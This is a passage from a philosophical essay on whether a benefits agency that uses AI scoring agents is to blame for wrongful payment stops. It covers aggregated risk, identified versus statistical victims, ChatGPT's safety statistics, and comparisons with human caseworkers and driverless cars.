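The formula also depends only on expected harm. A 1% chance that a software fault stops all 980,000 honest claimants at once has the same expected number of wrongful stops as Setting A. A sensible official would pay much more to avoid that risk, because no appeals desk or food bank could cope with so many people at once. In both examples, the number of people affected matters because it makes each person's position worse.

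### The Ford Pinto's risk, described in two ways

Simons also argues that the same risk can sound trivial or monstrous depending on how people describe it. He uses figures from the Ford Pinto controversy, in which the risk was 0.0000144 deaths per car, or about one in 69,000. Across 12.5 million cars, that comes to 180 deaths. If fault increased with the number of people exposed, an engineer who thought about one car would be nearly innocent and an engineer who thought about all of them would be close to a mass killer, even though both had designed the same car.

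The safety change that Ford rejected cost $11 a car, or $137.5 million for all 12.5 million cars. Both figures work out to about $764,000 for each death avoided, leaving aside injuries and damage. Whether the cost is described per car or in total, the change was too expensive if a life is valued at about $200,000, as in Ford's analysis, but worth making if a life is valued at $1 million.

This is a good argument that how the risk is described shouldn't affect the verdict, but it is no reason to prefer the smaller number. People tend to treat a risk of one in 69,000 as no risk at all, and an agency that mentions only a 1% risk encourages a similar mistake. A policy-setter would do better to consider both figures. If a 1% risk seems fine to her but 9,800 wrongful stops seem appalling, at least one of her reactions must be mistaken.

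### Two skiers who are each probably guilty

Hand's formula won't persuade moral absolutists, who think that some kinds of act are wrong whatever good they would do. Absolutists need a rule for cases in which they can't be certain whether an act is of a forbidden kind. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) argued that the obvious rule fails when people apply it more than once.

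In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, but nobody is certain whether the skier means to cause the avalanche. An absolutist who forbids killing the innocent might permit shooting only if the shooter is at least 95% sure that the skier is guilty.

Suppose two skiers are on separate slopes, and the person with the gun is 96% sure that each is guilty. The rule permits shooting either of them. But if the two judgements are independent, the chance that both skiers are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, so the rule forbids the pair of shots even though it permits each one separately. The problem gets worse with more cases: at 99% certainty in each, the chance that 1,000 independent judgements are all right is only about 0.004%.

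If a benefits agency stopped 16,000 payments in a year and wanted to be 95% sure that none of them belonged to an honest person, the chance of error on each stop could be no higher than about 1 in 312,000. No system that scores claims on circumstantial evidence is likely to be that accurate, so the agency would have to give up stopping payments based on a score.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, discusses the same problem using criminal trials, because many absolutists would allow someone to shoot the skier even if the danger was accidental. Anscombe, for example, thought there was an absolute prohibition on punishing someone known to be innocent. If this prohibition applies whenever there is any chance of innocence, courts must acquit everyone. If it requires complete certainty of innocence, it will almost never apply, since hardly anything is completely certain.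 So absolutists seem to need a threshold in between, and any such threshold leads to cases like the two skiers.

The same difficulty affects duties to help people. Huemer's example is donating to struggling artists who might produce a masterpiece. In the agency's case, suppose officials think saving a family from eviction is worth any amount of money but disregard chances below 5%. Two safeguards each have a 4% chance of saving one family. The officials may reject each safeguard on its own because it is too unlikely to help. But together the two have a nearly 8% chance of saving at least one family, so the officials must pay for both.

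### Adding up the year's stops

An absolutist could say that people have to add up their risks, so someone who has shot one skier may no longer shoot the other. Some pairs of acts do work like this. In one of Huemer's examples, cutting either of two wires will make a bomb safe, but cutting both will set it off, because cutting one wire changes what happens when someone cuts the other. But shooting one skier has no effect on whether the other is guilty. If each of two acts is permissible whether or not one does the other, doing both seems permissible too. Huemer calls this principle "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong".

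Adding up risks is especially implausible for policies. Huemer imagines courts that convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the accepted limit. If the limit is 5%, fewer than one in 20,000 of the people they convict would be innocent, a standard surely stricter than any real court's. Over a million convictions, these courts could still punish nearly 50 innocent people, so someone who added up the risks would have to forbid them to convict anyone.

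It is also unclear whose risks to include. If each jury had to count the risks that earlier juries had taken, the standard of proof would keep rising towards certainty. If each jury counted only its own risks, a jury that had already convicted somebody with a 4% chance of innocence might need to be 99% sure of the next defendant's guilt, while a new jury would need to be only 95% sure.

The benefits agency would face both difficulties. Suppose its AI agents were 99.9% sure about every stop. They could make 51 stops before the chance of at least one mistake passed 5%. At Setting A's rate of about 70 stops a day, they would use up this allowance before the end of 1 January and could not stop payments to a fraudster who claimed on 2 January. The agency could start a new AI agent with its own allowance after every 51 stops, but this would make no difference to the people whose payments it stopped.

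### Applying the limit to one person at a time

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, offer a better reply. They argue that prohibitions such as the one on killing the innocent exist to protect individual people. Each skier has a claim not to be shot unless the shooter is sure enough about that skier. The pair isn't a further person with a claim, so the shooter doesn't need to be 95% sure about both skiers together. A shooter who is 96% sure about each has met the standard for everyone with a claim.

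This seems right about what such prohibitions are for, and it suits a scoring system well. The agents already apply the threshold to one claim at a time, regardless of how many payments they have stopped that week. On this reply, the number of wrongful stops isn't enough to show that the agency has broken the prohibition. Whether it has depends on how sure the agency was about each person whose payment it stopped.

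Setting A does badly on that test. About 66% of the people who score between the two thresholds are honest, so stopping them would break even a rule that fraud must be more likely than not. Of the claims that score above the higher threshold, 86% are fraudulent, which on average meets a limit of one half but falls well short of 95%. Under the person-by-person approach, the agency does not have to add up its risks, but its actual threshold may still be impermissible.

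A defender of Setting A might prefer to apply the limit to each person's risk of being wronged instead. In January every honest claimant has only a 1% chance of a wrongful stop, far below 5%. But limiting this risk leads to strange results, as Huemer shows with an example about a soldier in a just war.

A soldier can end a war in any of three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it took. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. He can bomb a building that contains 500 people, with a 10% chance that they are all innocent civilians and a 90% chance that they are all combatants. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. A rule that nobody may face more than a 10% risk of having their rights violated would forbid shooting the brother but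 allow bombing the building or destroying a city. Most people would think shooting the brother is the least objectionable of the three and destroying a city is by far the worst.

Aboodi and colleagues could answer the part about the city. The limit in the skier case concerns how sure one must be that the target is guilty, but the soldier is certain that the people in the city are innocent. The 10% is only the chance that the missile will go to them. Likewise, the 1% in Setting A is the chance that the agents will stop an honest claimant, and it doesn't measure how good their grounds are for stopping her.

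The building is a more serious problem, and the agency could face a similar choice when one fault affects many claims. Suppose one employer's wage report makes 500 claims look fraudulent. There is a 10% chance that the report is wrong, in which case all 500 people are honest. An unrelated claim has a 10.1% chance of being honest. A limit of 10% would allow the agency to stop the 500 claims but not the single one, although stopping the 500 would wrong 50 people on average. A limit for each person therefore can't be the agency's only rule. It also has to consider how many people it will harm if it is mistaken, especially when one phone call to the employer could settle all 500 cases.

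### Giving a wrongful stop a finite weight

Huemer thinks the problem of risk counts against absolute prohibitions themselves. He suggests giving a wrong a finite, though possibly very large, weight. A probability *p* of committing the wrong then counts for *p* times that weight, and enough good can outweigh it. This removes the trouble with pairs of acts, because if the reasons for stopping each of two claims outweigh the reasons against, the reasons for stopping both also outweigh the reasons against stopping both.

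For a benefits agency, Huemer's solution amounts to setting the threshold by expected harm. Like Hand's formula, it multiplies harms by probabilities, so it needs the same assumption that harms to different people can be added together. It also allows strong protections, since someone could think that convicting an innocent person is a thousand times as bad as acquitting a guilty one and still avoid the paradox.

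Absolutists might instead try to limit their prohibitions to intended harm, on the ground that people usually know what they intend. Huemer replies that this doesn't remove the uncertainty. A court punishes a defendant intentionally, but it still has to decide how likely his guilt must be. Similarly, the agents stop a particular woman's payment on purpose. An agency that refused ever to harm honest people intentionally would still have to decide how sure to be that she was dishonest.

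Tenenbaum, in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects the multiplication. He argues that people who can't know whether they can perform a certain act have different options from people who do know, so their choice isn't just a risk-weighted version of a choice under certainty. For example, the agency doesn't know which claims are fraudulent, so it can't choose to stop only those. It can only choose to stop every claim above some score. On his view, we can't calculate how wrong this is by taking 38% of the wrongness of cutting off a woman known to be honest.

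This helps explain why a clerk who ignores a claimant's payslips seems to do a different kind of thing from a policy-setter who chooses a threshold. But the policy-setter still has to compare Setting A with Setting B, and rejecting multiplication removes the most obvious way to do that. The dispute probably matters little for benefits, since hardly anyone thinks avoiding a few weeks of wrongly withheld payments should take priority over every other good. It matters more when courts use scores to help decide who goes to prison.

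### What a million cases change

Even if scale doesn't make a policy-setter's fault worse in kind, it affects how much the agency owes. If each wrongful stop does £300 of harm beyond the arrears, full compensation under Setting A would cost £2.94 million a year. The agency could predict that figure to within about £60,000, so it can set the money aside in advance and can't claim that the bill was a surprise. A landlord who uses the same agents to screen forty good tenants has an expected bill of £120, but he will most likely owe nothing and might owe several hundred pounds.

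Checking is also more worthwhile when there are more cases, because an audit of 500 stopped claims costs about £12,500 whether the agency has 100,000 claimants or ten million. If the audit revealed a fault that causes a tenth of the wrongful stops under Setting B, and the agency could fix it at no cost, this would be worth 6p to each honest claimant. The audit's benefits would then exceed its cost in any agency with more than about 208,000 honest claimants. Skipping it could therefore be reasonable for a small agency and careless for a large one, even though their claimants faced the same risk.

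This example does not refute Simons's principles, because the large agency is at fault for omitting a precaution that was a small burden for an agency of its size. A small agency that omitted an equally worthwhile precaution would be just as careless.

Scale also weakens the excuse of not knowing. A landlord who wrongly rejects a good tenant can often say truthfully that he didn't expect it. Even if the agents wrongly rejected 5% of good tenants instead of 1%, he would have a 13% chance of rejecting none of his forty, so he could learn little from a clean record. Under Setting A, the benefits agency stops about 500 payments a week, enough for the whole audit. If an official still doesn't know how often the system is wrong a month or two after it starts, it is because she hasn't checked.

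## Whether it matters that the victims are unnamed when the threshold is set

An official who chooses Setting A can know almost everything about the 9,800 people it will wrongly stop except who they are. Thomas Schelling's 1968 essay drew attention to this kind of ignorance by contrasting a known girl who needs an operation with the unknown patients who will die if hospitals get worse. Schelling was describing how people behave, and philosophers later asked whether people are right to behave that way. Banzhaf traces economists' interest in the problem to twenty years earlier, in the early Cold War, when analysts comparing plans for bombing raids had to decide how to count the lives of the crews.

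In *The normative significance of identifiability*, Żuradzki (2018) tries to separate the different ways people can be unknown. Some victims become known afterwards, as an honest claimant does when she wins her appeal. Others stay unknown only because nobody finds out who they are, like honest claimants who never appeal. And sometimes there may be no fact to find out, such as which of the healthy children would have died without a mass vaccination.

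A fixed threshold determines whose payments stop, so the agency could in principle identify every victim, but it could not identify everyone who gains from catching fraud. If the savings keep an advice centre open, nobody could tell which claimants would otherwise have gone without help. Officials discussing a threshold can easily forget these people, because none of them will contact the agency to say they benefited.

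### The child in the well

In 1987 a child named Jessica McClure fell into a well in Texas, and people sent her family $700,000. In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, Norman Daniels (2012) compares her with the children who will fall into wells next year unless somebody caps the wells. Daniels at first saw no moral reason to do more for the child already in the well. Arguments on both sides persuaded him that reasonable people can disagree, and he asks how a government should make policy for citizens who disagree.

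One argument for favouring an identified victim is that her risk is concentrated. Żuradzki illustrates it with an example of five women. If nobody helps, Alice will die, and so will one of her four friends, though nobody knows which. A rescuer can save either Alice or the friend in danger, so one woman will die either way. But without help Alice is certain to die, while each friend has a 75% chance of surviving. Daniels thinks this difference matters morally. If the friend in danger were one of a hundred, each friend would have a 99% chance of surviving, and on his view the case for saving Alice would be even stronger.

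The philosopher Caspar Hare objected that people want to live, and a woman who dies is hardly better off for having had good odds. Żuradzki adds a case in which the argument favors the unidentified victims. Five men will all die unless someone helps, and the rescuer can either save Anthony for certain or save one of the other four without knowing which. If a chance of survival is a good that people should share fairly, it is fairer to give four men a 25% chance each than to give Anthony a 100% chance. This is awkward for anyone defending the ordinary preference for a known victim, though someone who cares only about sharing danger fairly could accept it.

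Another argument, which came up in a dispute about AIDS in Africa, is that a particular person in need has a special claim on us. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued in 2009 for putting prevention ahead of treatment, since prevention would save more people and their lives are just as real. Johann Frick argued that people already ill have a stronger claim, partly because we can identify them. Whatever its merits in medicine, the argument gives a benefits agency little reason to favour the claimants it can identify, because it owes every honest claimant her money whether or not anyone there has spoken to her. A woman who rings is owed a reply, but her right to the payment is no stronger than that of a woman who is too ill to ring.

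Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, gives a different reason for sometimes favouring identified people. He starts from the thought that a wrong often has a particular victim, as when I feed you contaminated meat. He proposes that, other things being equal, we should concentrate good effects on one person and spread bad effects over several. These rules favour saving Alice, but only if no fact settles which friend would have died, because the alternative then improves four women's chances without rescuing anyone in particular. Hare gives the rules little weight, since he would help two such statistical people before one identified person.

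Żuradzki finds the distinction arbitrary because it makes a doctor's duty depend on whether a vaccine fails at random or because of a gene. The distinction hardly matters for a threshold, because the agents' scores determine who loses her payment.

*Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal 2015) collects many of these arguments, and Nir Eyal's own chapter is sceptical about concentrated risk. Part of the difficulty is that "risk" can mean an objective chance or a chance given what somebody knows. A child walking towards an uncapped well tonight may be in as much danger as Jessica was, though nobody knows it. If we count only the risks we know about, the danger to the child becomes concentrated when somebody sees her from a window, and it seems odd that being seen should strengthen her claim. The same people also suffer whether or not anyone knows their names. If the official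 learned the 9,800 names in January instead of December, and did nothing with them, each person would lose the same amount of money.

### Two ambulances

Simons thinks it matters how concentrated the risk is, but not whether anyone knows the victim's name. In his example, one ambulance driver could speed five patients to hospital, knowing that this will kill a pedestrian. Another could speed a single patient there, with a 20% risk of killing a pedestrian. Both would cause one expected death for every five lives saved, but speeding the five patients is harder to justify because a pedestrian is certain to die. That is true even if the driver doesn't know who the pedestrian is. Clara didn't know the name of the man she drove over either, and it would be absurd for her to offer that as an excuse.

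Suppose instead that a driver with five patients is certain to hit one of a thousand people along the route, each of whom faces a 0.1% risk. This looks much more like a city's decision to let its ambulances speed, which many people accept. If Simons is right, the certainty that somebody will die matters less than how much of the danger falls on any one person.

Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, offers an argument for accepting risks that are spread across a group. When we deal with one person, we may do whatever gives her the best prospects, and dealing with a group may just be dealing with each member in this way. So if letting ambulances speed improves every resident's prospects, the city may allow it, even though it can be sure that some residents will die as a result. The argument stops applying once a driver sees a pedestrian in the road, because speeding is then no longer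 best for everyone.

### Following one claim

The 1% risk to an honest claimant under Setting A and the 38% chance that a stopped person is honest apply at different moments. The table follows one woman's claim as the agency learns more about it.

| What the agency has on record about her | People in that position | Chance that she is honest and loses her payment |
|---|---|---|
| She has made a claim | 1,000,000 | 1% |
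| Her score is high enough for a stop under Setting A | 25,800 | 38% |
| Her score lies between the two thresholds | 11,840 | 66% |
| Her payslips show that the stop is a mistake | 1 | almost 100% |

The policy-setter can fairly use the 1% figure when she compares thresholds in January. By the time the agents act in March, they have a score for a particular woman, and the risk that was spread over a million people is now concentrated in a much smaller group. An agency that defends the stop by quoting the 1% figure ignores what it has learned since January.

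As with the ambulances, the ratio of harm to benefit is the same for the policy and for a single stop. The policy makes about 0.61 wrongful stops for every fraud it catches, which matches the ratio for a single stop with a 38% chance of affecting an honest person and a 62% chance of catching a fraud. Anyone who considers only totals will see no difference between choosing the policy and making the stop, but anyone who agrees with Simons will want a better reason for the stop than for the policy.

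Otsuka would instead discount a complaint by the chance that *someone* suffers the harm. Setting A and Setting B are both practically certain to stop somebody wrongly, so considering this chance can remind officials that their victims are real, but it doesn't help them choose between the two settings.

An ordinary stop is still not equivalent to what Clara did. A 38% chance falls well short of individualized knowledge, and even 66% is a weak basis for saying that the agency *knew* she was honest. The agents' position is more like that of the driver with one patient, who takes a serious risk with somebody's life for a serious reason, although the agency's risk and reason are both much less serious. Unlike the driver, the agency can usually wait a few days to find out whether it is about to make a mistake.

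### When only the software has seen the score

The agency might reply that nobody there knew any of this. The policy-setter chose the threshold in January, the agents scored the claim in March, and no human saw the result.

A court in Singapore decided a question of this kind about trading software. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, caused software run by a company called B2C2 to sell ether at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day and argued that B2C2 had known the price must be a mistake. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that, because no human had been watching, it should look at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the software until the trades took place, and it ruled for B2C2. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

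The majority's approach would favour the benefits agency, because the person who set the threshold had only statistical knowledge. Mance's approach would be less favourable, because we would have to ask what an honest clerk would think on opening the woman's file. The case was about whether a contract was binding, so it doesn't settle how to judge harm to a claimant. But Mance's question seems the better one to ask about her. Suppose she uploads payslips that prove her earnings, an agent reads them, and the rule still tells it to stop her payment. A clerk who had read the payslips and stopped the payment would be like Clara. It would be strange if the agency could avoid that comparison by having software read them instead.

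In 1987 a US federal appeals court faced a version of this problem with human staff. A customer of the Bank of New England had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had failed to file the required reports. The court allowed the jury to combine what different employees knew. Otherwise a company could avoid knowing things by dividing up its work. The drawback is that a company may then be held to know something that no one in it understood.

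It seems fairest to separate blame from answerability. A score can't make an official a knowing wrongdoer if she has never seen it, though she may deserve blame for how she set things up. The agency should still answer for what was in its files. If the woman asks why it stopped her money when it had her payslips, the fact that nobody read them is part of her complaint.

Whether officials must find out who the victims would be before stopping a payment depends partly on how expensive it is to find out. In Frick's version of contractualism, it matters whether a test that would identify the victims is "simple and costless" or extremely expensive. Żuradzki objects that this doesn't address the cases in between, and that the right decision may come to depend on how keen an official is to find out. The objection has force if an incurious official may act as though the information didn't exist,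 but much less if the duty to find out depends on the expense of the test rather than the official's curiosity.

The agency can work out when a claim is worth checking. Suppose, as before, that a wrongful stop does £300 of harm and a paid fraud costs £1,000. An hour's check costs £25, and staff let through a quarter of the frauds and wrongly stop a tenth of the honest claimants. Checking a claim first then does less expected harm than stopping it at once if the claimant is more than about 53% likely to be honest. That likelihood averages 66% for claims between the two thresholds and 14% for claims above the higher one. The agents could apply the rule themselves and pass the doubtful cases to a clerk, so nobody would have to read every score. If concentrated risk matters beyond expected harm, as Simons thinks, the agency should also check some claims where the likelihood is below 53%.

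### Rokia

Philosophers who defend giving priority to identified victims often begin by saying that most people feel such victims should come first. The evidence that most people feel this way has become weaker.

The best-known experiments are in "Sympathy and Callousness" (2007), by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic. About 120 people received five one-dollar bills for filling in an unrelated survey, along with a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters described Rokia, a poor seven-year-old girl in Mali. Others gave figures about food shortages affecting millions of Africans. People who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, compared with $1.17 for those who read the figures.

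Other participants first read about research showing that people give more to identified victims. They gave $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 in response to the figures, so learning about the bias made people give less to the girl but not noticeably more to anyone else. In another experiment, with about 160 people, Rokia's story alone raised $2.38 and the figures alone raised $1.14. Showing the figures beside her story lowered donations to $1.43.

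These experiments changed several things at once, since Rokia is one person with an age, a face and a story, while the figures describe millions of people. An earlier experiment by Small and Loewenstein better isolated the effect of identification. According to Żuradzki, people gave more when the recipient had already been chosen than when the choice had yet to be made, even though they knew they would never learn anything about the recipient.

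In a 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying the victim and people's responses. Identification therefore explained about a quarter of 1% of the variation in responses. The effect was larger when the victim was a single poor child, shown in a photograph, who wasn't to blame for being in need.

In a study published in 2023, Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated two of the 2007 experiments with 1,004 people. They found no difference between the identified girl and the statistics, and so no bias for a warning to correct. The donations were hypothetical, and people may behave differently with real money. But Maier and his colleagues also reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data and found signs that journals had published successful experiments more readily than failed ones. They suggest that people may be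 insensitive to how many victims there are. Slovic, in *Valuing life*, still argues that people value a single endangered life highly but value the same life less when it is one of many.

A small effect weakens the argument that identified victims' special claim must have some merit because nearly everyone feels it. It doesn't prove that they have no such claim, because an unpopular moral view can be correct. The experiments also concern gifts to strangers, whereas the agency is taking money from people it owes. Żuradzki says the preference for harming unidentified rather than identified people is less well documented, although one study found people less willing to accept affirmative action when the people it disadvantaged were identified.

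Being identified can also make things worse for someone. In a 2005 study, Small and Loewenstein found that people punished identified wrongdoers more severely than unidentified ones. A clerk may have less sympathy for a claimant whose file is marked "suspected fraud" than for the same claimant counted anonymously in a percentage.

### From a percentage to a lawsuit

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07%, with some overlap, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share hadn't changed, about 1.35 million of them were showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or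 intent each week.

Some of the people counted in such figures had already been publicly identified. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their sixteen-year-old son, Adam. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over deaths. By February a court had grouped several mental-health cases in a single California proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had said they intended to file more.

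OpenAI also published test scores from more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated grader judged 91% of the new model's replies to meet the company's standard, up from 77% for the previous model. It would be meaningless to multiply the remaining 9% by 1.35 million and report about 120,000 failures a week.

The main reason is that OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it says the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Suppose one in fifty real conversations about suicide is as hard as those in the test, and the model fails 9% of these and 0.1% of the rest. Its overall failure rate would be under 0.3%, about a thirtieth of its rate on the test. With other assumptions it could be much higher, and we can't tell from the score which assumptions are right.

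OpenAI's own figures show that test results are only loosely connected to results in real conversations. On the test for psychosis, mania and similar problems, failures fell 89%, from 73% to 8%. The company estimates that they fell 65% in real conversations of this kind. It doesn't give the starting rate, so nobody can turn that figure into a number of people either. A 65% drop could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%.

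Failed replies don't correspond exactly to victims, because a reply can break one part of the standard without doing damage, and someone can come to harm even after a reply that met all of it. The experts who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Even the count of people in crisis depends on a threshold. OpenAI says that to detect a useful share of rare conversations it has to accept some false positives, as doctors do when they test for a rare disease. If 150 of every 100,000 users are planning suicide, a detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else would flag 135 people correctly and about 500 wrongly. These errors matter if a flag leads to a message to the user's family. OpenAI already notified parents about some teenagers' use, and in February it was planning to let adults name a trusted contact who could receive a notification.

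In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that ChatGPT now also keeps short, temporary notes about earlier signs of serious danger and uses them when a later conversation would look harmless by itself. Safe replies about suicide and self-harm improved by 39% in simulated cases spread over several conversations, and by 50% within a single long conversation. These are again gains on hard cases, with no starting rate given, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

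The notes also make the company's position more like that of the agency with a score in its files. A system that stores the danger signs has a record about a particular person, even if no employee reads it, while one that judges each message separately may have no such record. The Raines allege in their complaint that OpenAI's software had already flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nothing stopped the conversations. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

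Even if the allegation is true, it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI knew a reply would harm the boy. A high score meant that a message was probably about self-harm, not that the next reply was likely to be dangerous. But the signs all concerned him, and a company can have a duty to investigate long before it knows enough to be knowingly doing wrong.

### After the first successful appeals

Under Setting A the benefits agency wrongly stops about 188 people a week. If 30% of them appeal and win, the official will soon learn the names of about 57 of them each week. She expected this, so learning the names doesn't by itself show that she chose badly.

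She must restore the 57's payments and answer to them, and she can help them before the other 131 without thinking that their losses count for more. Żuradzki discusses a view, associated with the economist John Harsanyi, on which a public official should act as if she didn't know who anyone was. Even on that view she should correct the mistakes she finds, because all honest claimants would want an agency that does so before they knew what would happen to them.

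She can also learn from the appeals what she could only guess in January. She may have assumed that an average wrongful stop does £300 of harm. If the people who win appeals lost £700 each, she should doubt her choice, since Setting A was better than B only if the average was below £510. She can't simply switch to £700, because people who lost a great deal may be more likely to appeal, while some of the worst affected may be unable to. She would also have to ask some honest claimants who didn't appeal what they lost.

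The official should also look for causes of the errors. Suppose 12 of the first week's 57 successful appeals come from people with the same employer, whose wage reports are wrong. If its workers appeal as often as everyone else, the agents probably stopped about 40 honest people from that firm. If they stopped 44 of its workers in total, the next one they stop will have about a nine in ten chance of being honest. The official doesn't know that worker's name and may never have opened the file, but she now knows that a stop will very probably harm that person. If she then left the rule unchanged, it would be hard to distinguish her choice from what Clara did.

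With its later changes, OpenAI was partly looking for the pattern behind known failures. The company had said that long conversations were a particular difficulty, and by October 2025 it had built a test from long conversations likely to go wrong. The notes it introduced in May deal with danger that builds up gradually. Looking for such a pattern is the right response, though it leaves open whether the company should have started sooner.

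In the agency's case, the other 28 people from the firm haven't appealed. Some of them may believe they did something wrong. The official can find them by searching for the employer. She should pay them and write to explain the mistake without waiting for them to ring.

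## Whether making fewer errors than people do excuses the errors that remain

An official whose AI agents wrongly stop 9,800 honest claimants has an obvious defence if the caseworkers who used to do the job stopped more. Supporters of driverless cars argue the same way. In July 2026 a study found that the driverless taxis of Waymo, an American company, crash much less often than human drivers. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, responded in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people had expected such cars "to be flawless while quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

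Adkins is right that it would be perverse to reject a system because it makes 9,800 mistakes and keep caseworkers who make 14,700. The agency was therefore right to replace them, but it may still have been wrong to accept 9,800 mistakes.

### Better than what?

Suppose the caseworkers wrongly stopped 14,700 honest people a year and caught 12,000 frauds. The table compares the caseworkers with the agency's other options, using the same invented costs as before: £1,000 for each fraudulent claim paid, £300 for each wrongful stop and £40,000 for each extra member of staff. It leaves out the ordinary running costs of caseworkers and software.

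| Option | Frauds caught | Honest claimants stopped | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human caseworkers | 12,000 | 14,700 | £12.4 million |
| Setting A | 16,000 | 9,800 | £6.9 million |
| Setting A, with staff checking claims between the thresholds | 15,000 | 2,744 | £6.1 million |
| Setting B | 12,000 | 1,960 | £8.6 million |
| Stopping nobody | 0 | 0 | £20.0 million |

An agency can improve on the caseworkers it replaced and still run its system carelessly. Setting A does far better than either the caseworkers or stopping nobody, but adding staff checks to it would save about £800,000 a year and spare 7,056 people.

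The agency can compare the agents with the caseworkers to decide whether to bring the agents in, and with the best available setting to decide how to run them. It also has to ask whether stopping payments because of a score is worth doing at all. If the average fraud took only £100, Setting A would still do better than the caseworkers, but stopping nobody's payments would be better still.

The worse the caseworkers' record was, the easier it is to improve on. If they had wrongly stopped 50,000 people a year, the agency could claim an 80% improvement with the same 9,800 wrongful stops, and a woman who fell behind on her rent would be no better off. The caseworkers' record also stops changing once they have left, while scoring systems keep improving, so a setting that is easy to defend in its first year may be hard to defend by the fifth.

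Sometimes nobody has measured how often people make mistakes at the task. Utah judges its prescription system largely by how often doctors agree with it, but agreement can't show whether the system makes fewer mistakes than doctors do.

### The people the caseworkers would have paid

Setting A makes 4,900 fewer wrongful stops than the caseworkers did, but it also stops payments to some honest claimants whom the caseworkers would have paid. Suppose 5,000 honest claimants would lose their payments under either system.

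| Honest claimants | Agents stop | Agents pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers would have stopped | 5,000 | 9,700 | 14,700 |
| Caseworkers would have paid | 4,800 | 960,500 | 965,300 |
| Total | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |

The change spares 9,700 people, but it also stops 4,800 whom the caseworkers would have paid.

The philosopher Patrick Lin raised this problem about driverless cars in 2013. If they halved America's road deaths, from 32,000 a year to 16,000, they might do so by saving 20,000 people while being involved in 4,000 deaths that would not otherwise have happened. Lin found this exchange of some lives for others troubling.

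In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin agree that the objection would be powerful if the cars really sacrificed some people for others, because a liberal state may not trade away one person's basic rights to benefit the majority. But they deny that the cars do this, because, like ex ante contractualists, they judge whether a choice is in someone's interest by the risks at the time it is made. For example, modern glued-in windscreens occasionally delay a rescue so long that someone bleeds to death. By this standard, the windscreens were still in that person's interest, because they lowered everyone's risk before the crash.

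By this reasoning, an honest claimant whose risk of a wrongful stop falls from 1.5% to 1% has gained from the change, even if she turns out to be one of the 4,800. But Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin make an exception if the change raises the risk for an identifiable group.

The benefits agency may well have such a group. A caseworker who sees an odd payslip can ring the employer, while the agents only detect that it resembles payslips from past frauds. In the earlier example, a minority of honest claimants run a 4% risk under Setting A. If the caseworkers treated everybody alike, the minority's risk has risen from 1.5% to 4%, while everyone else's has fallen. Telling members of the minority about the 9,700 people spared would not answer their complaint. With staff checks, though, their risk would be about 1.1%, lower than under the caseworkers.

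In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey describes how driverless cars could create a similar group. A bus with 31 people aboard swerves into the path of a driverless car on a cliff road. If the car stays in its lane, the bus has about a 90% chance of going over the edge. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its one passenger has about a 10% chance of dying. A manufacturer that always put its own passengers first would have the car stay in its lane. As such cars spread, total deaths might still fall, but people in ordinary cars and buses, who would probably be poorer, would bear more of the remaining risk. Berkey argues that manufacturers should distribute the risks of the road fairly as well as reduce them.

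If nobody's risk has risen, the 4,800 do not seem to have a special complaint. The old system would have got their cases right, but people probably have no right to whichever method would have got their own case right. Suppose the agents had come first and the agency had then replaced them with caseworkers. That change would have spared 4,800 people and newly wronged 9,700. If being newly wronged gave people a special complaint, that complaint would count against either system whenever it replaced the other, and so would favour whichever system the agency happened to start with.

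Each of the 4,800 still has the ordinary complaint that she was honest and the agency stopped her payments, as do the 5,000 people whose payments both systems would have stopped. Sparing 9,700 others is a reason to prefer the agents to the caseworkers, but it doesn't excuse the agency for not checking her claim, just as a driver who hits a cyclist while texting isn't excused by being safer than the person who used to drive the same route. Only 1,960 honest people score above the higher threshold, so at least 2,840 of the 4,800 must score between the two thresholds, and staff checks would have spared about nine in ten of those.

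### Waymo's record

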